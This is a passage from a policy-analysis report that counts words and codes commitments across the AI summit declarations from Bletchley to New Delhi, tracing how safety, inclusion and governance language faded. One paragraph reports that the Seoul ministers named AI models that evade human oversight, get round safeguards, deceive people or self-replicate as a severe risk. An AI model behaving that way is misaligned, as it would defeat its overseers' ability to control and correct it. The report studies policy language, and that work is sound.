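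Leaving out the annex affects the count for safety far more than the counts for risk or frontier. The annex has 15 occurrences of safe or safety, one of risk and none of frontier, so including it would raise the leaders' total for safety from 12 to 27. The annex also shows how governments could write at length about safety without describing any danger. The word there mostly refers to a field of research, with institutes, a body of evidence and shared technical methods.

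### Which dangers governments named

At Bletchley, governments described two groups of risks. The declaration's third paragraph covers risks in everyday areas such as housing, employment, health and justice, and from AI that can manipulate content or generate deceptive material. The fourth covers the most capable models, which the governments said could cause "serious, even catastrophic" harm. It distinguishes deliberate misuse from unintended "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that systems do something other than what people intended. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and feared that frontier systems might also amplify disinformation. They added that the dangers were hard to predict because nobody fully understood what the models could do.

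The Seoul leaders named no particular danger. They used words from the risk family four times. Two of these are in the phrase "risk-based", which describes a way of regulating. The others refer to a "broad range of risks" and to the "benefits and risks" of AI.

The ministers' statement of the following day has the most detailed account of severe risk in the series. Its safety section is about as long as the whole leaders' declaration, but words from the risk family appear in it 14 times, compared with four in the declaration, and frontier appears ten times, compared with two. The word severe appears eight times in the statement and in none of the other four texts.

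The ministers described two severe risks. One is that a model could meaningfully help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them. The other is that a model could evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or replicating and adapting itself without human approval.

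The ministers referred to a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight, but mentioned only capability when discussing weapons. Propensity means what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. A model that can help make a weapon is dangerous mainly because of the people who might use it, while one that tends to deceive its overseers could be dangerous even if every user meant well. The ministers wanted more data on systems with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, and acknowledged the need to prevent both their misuse and their misalignment.

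They also suggest criteria for assessing such risks, including a model's capabilities and limitations, its safeguards and how well they resist attack, its foreseeable uses and misuses, the larger system around it, and its reach. Severity depends on what a model could do without appropriate mitigations, so a developer could not call a dangerous capability harmless just because it planned to add a filter. The ministers planned to identify risk thresholds on this basis.

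The ministers' account of severe risk is more detailed but narrower in scope. It leaves out cybersecurity and disinformation, both of which governments had singled out at Bletchley, and does not use the word "catastrophic". The British government still gave severe risks a prominent place when it announced the agreement. Its announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, names them in the title and explains them using the same two dangers that the ministers had named.

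In Paris nine months later, the only danger that governments called a risk was to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of the information people receive. They promised to "keep addressing" it, having already raised concerns about deceptive content and disinformation at Bletchley. The Paris Statement does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control.

The Paris text uses the word "risk" only once, but its signatories expressed other worries without it. They wanted to avoid market concentration, reduce inequalities and digital divides, and study AI's effects on jobs and energy use. The problems the text identifies mostly concern how AI's benefits and harms are distributed, rather than the behaviour or misuse of powerful models.

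Its references to safety are equally thin. Two of the six are in lists of adjectives, one is in a list of subjects for a "global reflection", and the other three are in the short paragraph that thanks the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work. None of the six explains what people need to be kept safe from. A commentary in the Deccan Herald said that readers "had to squint" to find anything on safety in the statement.

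*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, cites a Times report that the United States had insisted on a text without any reference to existential risk, which usually means a danger to the survival of humanity. If the report is correct, the United States was asking to exclude a phrase that none of the earlier declarations had used. The closest wording in the series is "catastrophic", in the Bletchley declaration.

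### Did safety survive in New Delhi as security?

The New Delhi declaration names no risks. Its closest thing to a warning is a reference to AI's growing demands on energy, infrastructure and natural resources. The Khaleej Times article *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) took its headline from another phrase in the declaration and reported criticism that the text was too generic to protect the public.

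CEPA and the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, draw different conclusions from this passage. Bologa stresses that the words "risk" and "safety" are absent, which the counts confirm. She reads the declaration as mentioning security and then favouring voluntary measures, technical tools and shared guidance as the response. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) agrees that safety is no longer the summits' organising idea, but discusses New Delhi under the heading "AI safety abides" and cites the phrase "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as evidence.

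Much of the evidence in Brookings concerns the summit rather than the declaration. Bengio presented a new edition of the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, and civil society organisations discussed how to test models that are too capable for existing benchmarks. This is good evidence that people at the summit still worked on safety, but the governments did not mention Bengio's report in their declaration, although the ministers in Seoul had welcomed the prospect of its final version.

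One measure of the New Delhi declaration supports Brookings's view. Its section "Secure and Trusted AI" has 102 words, or 11 per cent of the text, while the Paris text's paragraph on trust and safety has 69, or 9 per cent. Governments therefore gave the subject slightly more room in New Delhi, even though they no longer called it safety.

A better test of the Brookings reading is whether security in New Delhi covers what safety covered at Bletchley.

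| | Safety at Bletchley | Security in New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | Misuse, loss of control, catastrophic harm | None named |
| Areas of concern | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation | None named |
| AI systems | Frontier models in particular | AI in general |
| Urgency | "especially urgent" | "remains important" |
| Response | Safety testing, evaluations, transparency, research | Voluntary industry measures, technical solutions, policy frameworks, shared tools and benchmarks |

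The responses overlap to some extent, since benchmarks and technical tools are part of safety testing, but the New Delhi text no longer mentions the dangers. One of its sentences is so close to one in the Bletchley Declaration that the drafters may well have adapted it. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks and of actions to address them" was especially urgent. In New Delhi, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects" remained important. The newer sentence is less urgent, omits actions, and replaces "risks" with "aspects". A security aspect could just as well be a benefit, such as better defences against hackers. Bologa's quotation makes the passage a little stronger than it is, because she has the security aspects themselves remaining important, rather than the work of understanding them.

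Governments had also named security separately from safety earlier in the series. The ministers in Seoul wrote "safety and security" four times and "safe, secure and trustworthy" five times. The second phrase also appears in the leaders' declaration and the Paris Statement. In New Delhi it became "secure, trustworthy and robust". Diplomats often string together words with similar meanings, so the earlier wording does not prove that they saw a sharp distinction. But since "secure" already appeared beside "safe", it is hard to argue that the New Delhi text used "secure" to replace "safe".

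The words "secure" and "security" became less frequent as "safety" disappeared. They occur nine times in the ministers' statement, or 5.1 times per 1,000 words, and three times in the New Delhi Declaration, or 3.4 times per 1,000 words. These counts leave out unrelated uses such as food security and the UN Security Council.

In computing, security usually means protecting a system against attackers who want to steal it, tamper with it or trick it. If governments meant this by "security in AI systems", the term leaves out much of what worried them at Bletchley. A secure model could still help an authorised user design a weapon, or pursue a goal its developers never intended. The word "robust" covers some further risks, since a robust system keeps working properly under unusual conditions or attack, but such a system can also do harmful things reliably.

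Security could instead mean national or public security, which would include weapons and cyberattacks, though not obviously a loss of control over AI. The summits' focus on civil uses, which the AI Action Summit stated in a note to the Paris Statement, makes a military meaning unlikely but does not rule out terrorism or crime. The declaration does not define the term. Brookings is right that safety work continued around the summit and that some of its methods still appear in the text, but the wording gives little support to the idea that governments had only renamed the same concerns.

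It is also unlikely that the hosts simply preferred a different vocabulary. India joined the Seoul ministers' statement, in which "safety" occurs 25 times. In December 2023 it had also hosted ministers of the 29-member Global Partnership on AI in New Delhi. As *AI Safety* (2024) notes, their declaration leaned further towards innovation than Bletchley's, but "safe" was still the first adjective in its description of the AI they wanted.

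## Did innovation and inclusion take the place of safety?

Accounts of the summits often say that governments stopped talking about safety and talked about innovation and inclusion instead. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, wrote that South Korea had dropped "safety" from the Seoul summit's name and made innovation and inclusion core pillars. Nawar, in *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, also dates the change to Seoul and says New Delhi added "social inclusion" to the agenda. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, describes a move from a "safety-only" approach to a "safety-and-growth" one.

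These accounts describe the summits' names and programmes fairly, but they fit the outcome documents much less well. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, words for risk, safety and the frontier fell from 41 occurrences to none. Words for innovation rose by only two occurrences, and words for inclusion fell from six to none.

| Word family | Bletchley | Seoul, leaders | Seoul, ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
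|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| innovation | 2 (1.8) | 5 (7.3) | 7 (4.0) | 3 (3.8) | 4 (4.5) |
| inclusion | 6 (5.3) | 5 (7.3) | 6 (3.4) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |
| governance | 1 (0.9) | 6 (8.8) | 5 (2.8) | 5 (6.3) | 0 |
| human rights | 3 (2.6) | 1 (1.5) | 2 (1.1) | 3 (3.8) | 0 |
| sustainability | 3 (2.6) | 3 (4.4) | 4 (2.3) | 6 (7.5) | 0 |
| access | 1 (0.9) | 0 | 3 (1.7) | 1 (1.3) | 7 (7.9) |
| adoption | 0 | 1 (1.5) | 1 (0.6) | 1 (1.3) | 7 (7.9) |

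Figures in brackets are rates per 1,000 words. The sustainability family consists of "sustainable" and "sustainability" but not "sustain", the access family includes "accessible" and "accessibility", and the adoption family includes "adopt" and "adopted". The counts exclude section headings, which matters for the New Delhi declaration because one of its headings contains "Innovation" and another "Access". The New Delhi counts use the copy of the declaration from the Embassy of India in Belgrade.

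### Innovation hardly increased

The rate for innovation is two and a half times as high in New Delhi as at Bletchley, but the word occurs only four times in the New Delhi text and twice in the Bletchley text. The binomial test gives a probability of 42 per cent for a split at least this uneven. A one-sided test, which assumes a rise was expected and ignores splits in the other direction, gives 24 per cent. The word would have needed to occur seven times in New Delhi to pass the 5 per cent threshold. The largest gap in the row, between Bletchley and the Seoul leaders' text, doesn't pass it either, at 11 per cent.

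The Seoul leaders' high rate also comes entirely from the summit's slogan. In the UK Government's copy, all five mentions of innovation are in phrases such as "safe, innovative and inclusive AI ecosystems". Excluding the slogan also lowers the ministers' count from seven to five.

Governments changed what they meant by innovation more than how often they mentioned it. At Bletchley, they used the word mainly to describe a way of regulating, agreeing that countries should consider a "pro-innovation" approach. In Seoul, ministers treated innovation as industrial policy. They wrote about investment, research, training and intellectual property, and about helping small firms and universities get what they need to work with AI. In Paris, governments wanted innovation to thrive while "avoiding market concentration". In the New Delhi declaration, two of the four uses of the word refer to local innovation,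 meaning that more countries should be able to build systems suited to their own needs. That is close to what other governments had called inclusion, so the two ideas are hard to separate by counting words.

"Growth", the other half of Torchio's pair, is no better as a sign of change. It appears twice in the Bletchley text, in neither Seoul text, and once each in the Paris and New Delhi texts. The Bletchley text also covered more than safety. The UK Government's copy opens with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI, and its first paragraph welcomes work on economic growth, innovation and human rights before any mention of risk.

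### What "inclusive" meant

The Bletchley Declaration mentions inclusion as many times as the much longer ministers' statement from Seoul, and at a slightly higher rate than the Paris Statement, which has "inclusive" in its title. Inclusion would probably have been rare at Bletchley if it had later replaced safety.

Governments used "inclusive" in at least three senses. It could mean that many countries take part in a process, that companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments, or that AI serves poorer people and countries as well as rich ones.

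| Sense | Bletchley | Seoul, leaders | Seoul, ministers | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many countries take part | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The process is open beyond governments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI and its benefits reach everyone | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Slogan, with no clear sense | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

In the Bletchley declaration, three of the six occurrences concern participation by countries. Governments resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety, to sustain an inclusive global dialogue, and to work together in an inclusive manner on the risks of AI. Here inclusion is part of the safety agenda, because the governments believed that cross-border risks required many countries to cooperate. The other three occurrences concern benefits, as when the declaration links "inclusive AI" to the digital divide, the gap between people with and without access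 to digital technology.

The ministers' statement from the AI Seoul Summit has a whole section on inclusivity, most of it about benefits. The ministers recognise that the benefits of AI "should be shared equitably", mention vulnerable groups, and promise to promote AI education. Only one occurrence is clearly about participation, in a passage where they say they want developing countries to join discussions on governance. One of the three occurrences in the benefits row is doubtful, since "the inclusive development of AI systems" could refer to who builds the systems rather than who gains from them.

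The participants changed in Paris, where the AI Action Summit's statement twice put "inclusive" next to "multi-stakeholder", the usual diplomatic word for a process that also admits companies and civil society. It used the word twice more to describe AI itself, as "open, inclusive, transparent" and as "sustainable and inclusive", without explaining what would make it so.

Although the rates at Bletchley and in Paris were similar, the meaning of inclusion changed. At Bletchley it meant in part that more governments should work on dangerous models, but by Paris it no longer had that meaning.

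### Access instead of inclusion in New Delhi

The word appears six times in the Bletchley Declaration and never in the New Delhi Declaration. The test gives a 4 per cent probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance, so the counts alone are weak evidence that the omission was deliberate. But the host's own documents make an accident very unlikely.

Two of India's seven themes for the summit were originally "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" and "Safe and Trusted AI". Both names appear in IndiaAI's *About the Summit*, the official page on the agenda, and in the Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), which the Indian government published on 20 January. In the declaration a month later, they became "Access for Social Empowerment" and "Secure and Trusted AI". The other five themes kept their names, except that one lost the words "AI for". The new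 headings were already in the revised draft that the Council of the European Union sent to member governments on 10 February in *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026). India was not averse to the word "inclusion", since IndiaAI's page uses it or "inclusive" more than ten times.

The words access, adoption, affordability and diffusion dominate the declaration. The access and adoption word families occur seven times each, "affordable" and "affordability" three times between them, "diffusion" twice, and "democratizing" and "democratic" once each. The total is 21, or 23.6 per 1,000 words, higher than the rate for risk at Bletchley. The same five families occur once at Bletchley, twice in the Seoul leaders' text, four times in the ministers' statement and twice in Paris.

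Even those few earlier occurrences often mean something else. The Seoul leaders' one use of "adoption" is about a United Nations resolution, and the signatories in Paris wrote "adopted" about the Global Digital Compact, another UN text. Counting only the uptake of AI, the adoption family appears zero times at Bletchley, then zero, one, zero and six times. The exception in New Delhi concerns the adoption of technical solutions for security. "Democratic" also changed its meaning. The leaders in Seoul wanted to protect "democratic values" and the rule of law, while in New Delhi the word refers to spreading AI and the resources for building it widely, a goal that governments of any kind can endorse.

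CSIS interpreted the "action" in the Paris summit's name as AI adoption. That may describe the event well, but the closest phrase in the Paris text is "encouraging AI deployment". The description fits the wording of the New Delhi text better. According to CEPA's commentary, that text promises growth and diffusion, and the counts strongly support the point about diffusion.

### The weakness of a fixed word list

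The New Delhi declaration does not use the word "inclusive", but it does call for sharing the benefits of AI. Its first sentence says that the promise of AI is best realised "only when its benefits are shared by humanity", and most of its sections are about how people and countries might obtain AI and use it. Someone who searched only for word families chosen in November 2023, after reading the Bletchley Declaration, would have missed this and wrongly concluded that governments had given up on sharing the benefits.

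Choosing new words to count after reading the New Delhi text creates the opposite problem, because every text uses some words unusually often. The 21 occurrences therefore describe the declaration's vocabulary but don't measure how much governments' interest grew.

A partial remedy is to look for the older terms in later texts as well as the newer terms in earlier ones. In the earlier texts, governments also wrote about inclusion by naming those who were left behind. "Divide" or "divides" occurs once in the Bletchley text, once in each Seoul text and three times in the Paris text. "Developing countries" occurs once in Bletchley, twice in the ministers' statement and once in Paris. Neither term occurs in the New Delhi text, although India presented the summit as the first in the series held in the Global South, and IndiaAI complains on its page of a widening "Global AI Divide" and of AI resources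 concentrated in a few nations and corporations.

So the change from inclusion to access altered the meaning as well as the word. The declaration offers AI to "all countries" and "all sections of society" without saying who lacks it or why. The theme also became narrower. IndiaAI's page defined the inclusion theme as encouraging systems that "accommodate the diverse needs, identities, and experiences of all users", which is a demand on the people who design AI. The Press Information Bureau described the same theme as participation through shared solutions and scalable models, and the declaration is much closer to the second description. Its section on access covers individuals obtaining knowledge, services and opportunities from AI, but not how the systems should be built.

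Some accounts of the summit put back words that the declaration had left out. The headline of *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital governance, applies the word "inclusive" to AI development. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from News On AIR, part of India's public broadcaster, says that under the declaration benefits must be "equitably shared". The signatories wrote only "shared", which leaves open how much each country should get. The paraphrases are understandable because the text is vague, but a reader who relied on them would miss the change in vocabulary.

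Measured by participation, New Delhi was probably the most inclusive of the four summits. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (2026) gives 600,000 recorded participants, compared with over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. These figures are not really comparable, since Bletchley was a small, invitation-only meeting and New Delhi included a public exhibition. But New Delhi also had the most signatories, so the disappearance of the word "inclusive" does not mean that the summit excluded anyone.

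### Governance, human rights and sustainability

Three other subjects that appear in every earlier text are also missing from the New Delhi text. Their histories differ, and only some of the changes are clear from looking at each word separately.

"Governance" occurs only once in the Bletchley declaration, in the sentence on a "proportionate governance and regulatory approach". It became common in Seoul, where the leaders used it in six of their nine paragraphs. Its absence from the New Delhi text is therefore a change from Paris, where it occurs five times, rather than from Bletchley. The test gives 2 per cent for the drop after Paris. "Regulation" and "regulatory" both occur in the Bletchley declaration but in none of the later texts.

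The closest substitutes for "governance" in the New Delhi declaration are "international cooperation" and "appropriate policy frameworks". Both are weaker, because governance suggests rules or institutions, whereas countries can cooperate on research or training without agreeing any rules. When the EU endorsed the declaration, the European Commission's press release *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) said that the EU was reaffirming its commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". The EU had to state this aim separately because the joint text has no such phrase.

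The term "human rights" appears only one to three times in each of the earlier texts. A drop from three mentions at Bletchley to none in New Delhi has a 26 per cent probability of happening by chance, so the count proves little. The lack of a substitute in the New Delhi text is stronger evidence. Governments at Bletchley welcomed efforts to protect human rights, and in Paris they wanted AI to be "human rights based". In New Delhi they referred instead to the public interest, national laws and national sovereignty, none of which gives an individual a claim against a government.

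Sustainability peaked in Paris, with six occurrences, and the later fall to none has a probability of 1 per cent. At Bletchley the word referred only to development and growth, but in Paris three of the six occurrences were about making AI itself sustainable. Müller and Spielkamp, the directors of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, wrote in *AI Action Summit in Paris* that this debate had entered international politics and was there to stay. It had entered the summit texts earlier, in Seoul, where ministers asked developers to consider their energy use and recommended low-power chips. Part of it remained in New Delhi, where the signatories still wanted energy-efficient systems and recognised AI's growing demands on natural resources. But energy efficiency is a narrower aim than sustainability, because a company can halve the energy needed for each answer and still use more in total if people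 ask more than twice as many questions.

The word families for inclusion, governance, human rights and sustainability occur a total of 63 times in the first four texts. At the same average rate, the New Delhi Declaration would have about 13 occurrences, but it has none. This comparison has the same weakness as the one for access, because three of the four families were chosen after their absence had become obvious. Still, all four families appear in each of the first four texts, including the Seoul leaders' declaration, which is more than 200 words shorter than New Delhi's. Every earlier text also mentions the United Nations or its development goals, but the body of the New Delhi Declaration mentions neither.

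The agenda had narrowed by the New Delhi declaration. Mentions of innovation barely increased, and inclusion disappeared by name along with safety, so the wording does not support the usual summary that innovation and inclusion replaced safety. The Bletchley and Paris declarations covered the benefits of AI, its dangers, the rights of the people affected and the rules that might apply. The New Delhi declaration was almost entirely about how to spread AI, with short passages on security and energy. Word counts cannot show whether India gave up the missing words to win the signature of the United States.

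### Did Paris turn to present harms?

Some observers thought the decline of safety language was an improvement. The fullest version of this view is an essay carried by eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade and development. CADE's *Paris AI Action Summit shifts focus to innovation, employment, and public good* identifies the essay as a blog post by Jovan Kurbalija, "The Paris AI Summit: A Diplomatic Failure or a Strategic Success?"

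Kurbalija argues that Bletchley focused on speculative, long-term dangers and that Paris redirected attention to problems people already have. He cites the Paris Statement's passages on jobs, consumer protection and market concentration. On this view, fewer mentions of risk do not mean less concern about harm, because governments were now discussing different harms under other names. He also quotes US Vice-President JD Vance, who told the summit that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whom the regulation would benefit.

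The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* also welcomed the shift from "AI safety" rhetoric to sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and the future of work. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University was blunter in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025). He argues that the supposed victory of innovation over regulation is only part of the story, even though it received most of the press coverage.

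Kurbalija writes that "safety" and "risk" dominated Bletchley and Seoul, while Paris emphasised "innovation", "governance" and the "public good". He is right about safety and risk in the Bletchley text and the Seoul ministers' text. But "innovation" and "governance" both occur at lower rates in the Paris text than in the Seoul leaders' text, so neither was new. His claim about the public good is better supported, if "public interest" counts as the same idea. That phrase occurs five times in the Paris text and in none of the earlier texts, although four of the five are in the paragraph on the platform for public interest AI.

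The Oxford comparison also has less support in the wording than it seems to. The term "human rights" appears three times in both the Bletchley and Paris texts, and inclusion appears at almost the same rate in both. Sustainability rises from three occurrences to six in a shorter text, but the test gives 17 per cent. Work is the clearest case. The Bletchley text only listed employment among the areas where AI was already in use, while the Paris text gave it a priority and a paragraph of its own.

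Critics replied that Paris had neglected present harms as well. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended the summit, wrote for RUSI that discussion of current harms, "requiring no flights of fancy", was also notably muted. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute objected that much of the summit was about making AI safe for companies and states rather than for the public. Euronews (2025) reported that experts saw much of the declaration as just words.

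These criticisms are mostly about the event, but the statement gives them some support. Consumer protection, one of Kurbalija's examples, is one item in a long list of subjects for "global reflection". On jobs, the signatories recognised a need for more knowledge and mentioned a network of observatories to provide it. But the comparison with Bletchley is less one-sided than the essay suggests. The third paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration covers fairness, bias, privacy, data protection, accountability and human oversight, and calls these issues "critically important". None of those six terms appears in the Paris statement. The Paris statement added market concentration, consumers and gender equality, so governments replaced one incomplete list of present concerns with another. No text in the series mentions discrimination or surveillance.

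The New Delhi declaration does not fit well with the argument that governments had turned from distant dangers to present ones. If they had, it should have continued with jobs, inequality and market power. IndiaAI's page still named disrupted employment, worsening bias and rising energy use as urgent problems, but only energy reached the declaration. The declaration mentions employment only in terms of training people for "a future AI driven economy", and does not suggest that anyone might lose a job. Global Government Forum reports that, under one of the summit's separate voluntary pledges, AI companies and other organisations will gather evidence for policymakers on how AI affects jobs.

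## What do the signatories undertake to do, and what was dropped?

At Bletchley, governments resolved to support a network of safety research and to bring more countries into their cooperation on frontier AI. In New Delhi, they mostly took note of voluntary initiatives and promised nothing specific enough for an outsider to check. The most specific promise in the series came from the ministers in Seoul, who planned to identify thresholds for severe risk and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Such thresholds do not appear in the Paris or New Delhi texts.

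Word counts cannot show what the signatories undertake to do or what was dropped, so commitments need their own coding rule. Governments can write "safety" 25 times without committing themselves to anything, and a sentence with none of the counted words can be a firm promise.

### A coding rule for commitments

Since 1996, research groups at the University of Toronto have checked whether G7 members keep their summit promises. They later did the same for the G20 and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Their handbook, the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), defines a commitment as a collectively agreed statement of intent that is "discrete, precise, politically binding and future oriented".

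Discrete means each separate action or goal counts once, so a sentence that promises two actions usually contains two commitments. Precise means someone could measure the result. The manual's coders reject "peace" or "prosperity" on its own but accept "growth", because gross domestic product measures it. The members must also bind themselves, or an organisation they control, rather than tell others what to do.

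For the summit texts, the definition comes down to four questions:

1. Do the signatories themselves have to act?
2. Does the verb bind them to act?
3. Is the action still to come, or will it continue?
4. Could an outsider check a year later whether they had done it?

A statement counts as a commitment if the answer to all four questions is yes. This rule differs from the Toronto manual on two verbs. In one of the manual's lists, "affirm" is highly binding, but at Bletchley governments mostly affirmed opinions, such as the view that safety testing is the developers' responsibility. This report therefore counts "affirm" only if an intention to act follows. "Recognize" is weakly binding in the same list, but under the manual's main list "recognize the importance" is not a commitment. This report never counts "recognize" as a commitment.

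The next table applies the rule to one sentence from each text, chosen because it is among the strongest candidates there.

| Text | Statement | Signatories act? | Binding verb? | Still to come? | Checkable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | "resolve to support an internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Commitment |
| Seoul, leaders | "will actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in conversations on AI governance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely | Doubtful |
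| Seoul, ministers | "plan to collaborate" to identify thresholds for severe risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Commitment |
| Paris | "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate" a global dialogue and a scientific panel on AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Commitment |
| New Delhi | "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No commitment |

The Bletchley sentence passes because anyone can check whether a research network exists, although "support" leaves open how much each government should contribute. The Seoul leaders' sentence is harder to judge. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that it committed governments to including a wide range of stakeholders. The verb is firm, but almost any conference with a few outside guests would satisfy the commitment.

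The Paris promise was not new, because governments had already agreed to the dialogue and the panel in the Global Digital Compact. A repeated promise still counts under the Toronto rules, on the assumption that promises tend to lapse or weaken if a later summit does not renew them.

The New Delhi sentence fails only on the last question. "Serve humanity" is as hard to measure as "prosperity", and the signatories don't say what they would do to foster understanding. The only other candidate is the closing statement that they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations", which fails for the same reason. A generous coder might count one or both as commitments, but zero is the better count for the New Delhi Declaration.

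The rule separates commitments from other statements, but commitments also differ in strength. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) compares international agreements on three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds states, precision is how clearly it defines what they must do, and delegation is how much authority they give third parties to interpret and apply it or settle disputes. The three can vary independently. For example, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West agreement on security, was explicitly not legally binding but was moderately precise.

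Abbott and colleagues rate the G7 low on legal obligation, precision and delegation to outside bodies, and the AI summits belong in the same category. None of the five texts is legally binding or gives an outside body the power to judge whether governments have kept their commitments. The texts differ most in precision. Precision also matters more here because, when no court or agency can interpret a vague promise, the governments that made it decide what it means.

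### From "resolve" to "take note"

The table lists verbs from most to least binding. The counts include only verbs whose subject is the signatories, as in "we resolve", which excludes phrases such as "Noting that". The table leaves out verbs of opinion, such as "affirm" and "welcome", except for "recognise".

| Verb | What it promises | Bletchley | Seoul, leaders | Seoul, ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
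|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| resolve to | a decision to act | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| are committed to, reaffirm commitment | an acknowledged promise | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| will | future action | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| plan to, intend to | an intention, which can change | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| seek to, aim to, strive to | an effort, not a result | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| support, continue to | often no more than present efforts | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
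| recognise | nothing, but it expresses a view | 2 | 3 | 13 | 2 | 6 |
| note, take note of | nothing | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The order near the top is debatable, since it is hard to say whether a government that "resolves" to do something has promised more than one that "is committed" to it. According to the Global Governance Program, "support" for an institution's efforts can be a commitment, but "support" for its principles or role is not. The ranking has some practical value. In a sample of promises from the 1996 G7 summit, members' average compliance was 78 per cent for the more ambitious promises, as judged mainly by their verbs, and 60 per cent for the rest.

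The firmest verbs, counted in the first four rows, appear in every text. There are 4 uses at Bletchley, 1 in the Seoul leaders' text, 9 in the ministers' statement, 2 in Paris and 2 in New Delhi. These numbers are far too small to prove a decline. The wording that followed the verbs changed more clearly. At Bletchley, governments resolved to support research and to extend their cooperation to more countries, while in New Delhi they were committed to their own aspirations.

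The Bletchley promises were weaker than "resolve" suggests. All four were about cooperation, dialogue or research, and none required a government to restrict or regulate anything. The UK Government's copy of the text also contains "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times and refers twice to national circumstances. Abbott and colleagues describe binding treaties that qualify obligations in the same way. The UN climate convention, for example, requires parties to act against greenhouse gases only after considering their national priorities and circumstances.

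The phrase at the bottom of the table, "take note of", has an official meaning at the United Nations. The General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001) confirms that both terms are neutral and "constitute neither approval nor disapproval". The Assembly's president submitted it as a draft decision in August 2001, and the Assembly adopted it on 7 September as decision 55/488.

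The decision does not apply to the AI summits, which are not UN meetings, but diplomats who work with UN texts know the usage. The earlier summit texts suggest that drafters followed it, using the less approving verb, "note", for promises made by others. In their declaration, the Seoul leaders "welcome" their own statement on safety science but only "note" the companies' safety commitments. In Paris, governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and, in the same sentence, noted the voluntary commitments launched at those summits.

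In New Delhi, governments "took note" six times, each time of one or more of the summit's own initiatives. If the phrase is read in its UN sense, a government could endorse the declaration without approving of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI or the playbooks. That reading may be too strict, since the signatories also described the initiatives favourably, calling one a "practical platform". But they did not undertake to use, fund or join any of them.

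The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the AI Impact Summit declaration, once in the Paris Statement and in none of the three earlier texts. On the binomial test used for the word families, the probability of a ten-to-zero difference between New Delhi and Bletchley arising by chance is about 3 in 10,000. That figure overstates the certainty, because drafters who attach the same label to every initiative have made a single decision. The rise in "note" and "take note" from two uses to six is not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

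"Non-binding" occurs three times in the New Delhi text and never in the others. The signatories used it for the charter, the Trusted AI Commons, and guidelines and principles in general. CADE wrote that the declaration itself is described as voluntary and non-binding. The declaration is legally both, but the signatories applied the words to the initiatives, which would have been optional even if the declaration had been a treaty.

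### Weak verbs in the safety section at Seoul

The Seoul ministers' statement is the best example of a declaration that discusses a subject in detail without using the language of commitment. Its safety section gives the most detailed account of severe risks in the series, but never uses the phrase "we are committed". That phrase appears twice in the section on innovation and twice in the section on inclusivity.

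The other verbs show the same pattern. In the safety section, "we" is the subject of 16 verbs, and only two of them ("plan to" and "aim towards") announce an action. In the other 14 cases, the ministers recognise, acknowledge, affirm, stress, note or encourage. Three of the ten verbs under innovation announce an action, as do six of the nine under inclusivity.

Some of the weak verbs introduce serious matters. The ministers "recognize our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own countries. This is more specific than anything about domestic policy in the Bletchley Declaration, which said that governments' agenda would focus on "building respective risk-based policies". But the declaration announced future work, whereas the ministers did not say that they would perform the role they described. Computer Weekly reported the passage as a commitment by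 governments and called the frameworks "interoperable", a word the ministers had used for safety testing and similar work.

Firm verbs, on the other hand, can introduce commitments that require very little. The ministers are "committed to supporting and promoting advancements in AI technologies", which most of their governments would presumably have done without a summit. The promise is also too vague for an outsider to say what would count as breaking it.

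The ministers' two most specific promises on safety come at the end of the statement, in a section called "Way Forward". In the first, they "resolve to work together to advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk". This is the only time they use "resolve", Bletchley's verb for an undertaking. The second is the task on thresholds, the only task in any of the five texts that has a deadline. A count limited to the safety section, or to sentences containing "committed", would leave out both promises.

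### Five undertakings from Bletchley to New Delhi

Following each undertaking through all the texts shows which ones later summits repeated or left out. "Made" marks an undertaking's first appearance in the series. "Weakened" means a vaguer or less demanding statement on the same subject replaced it.

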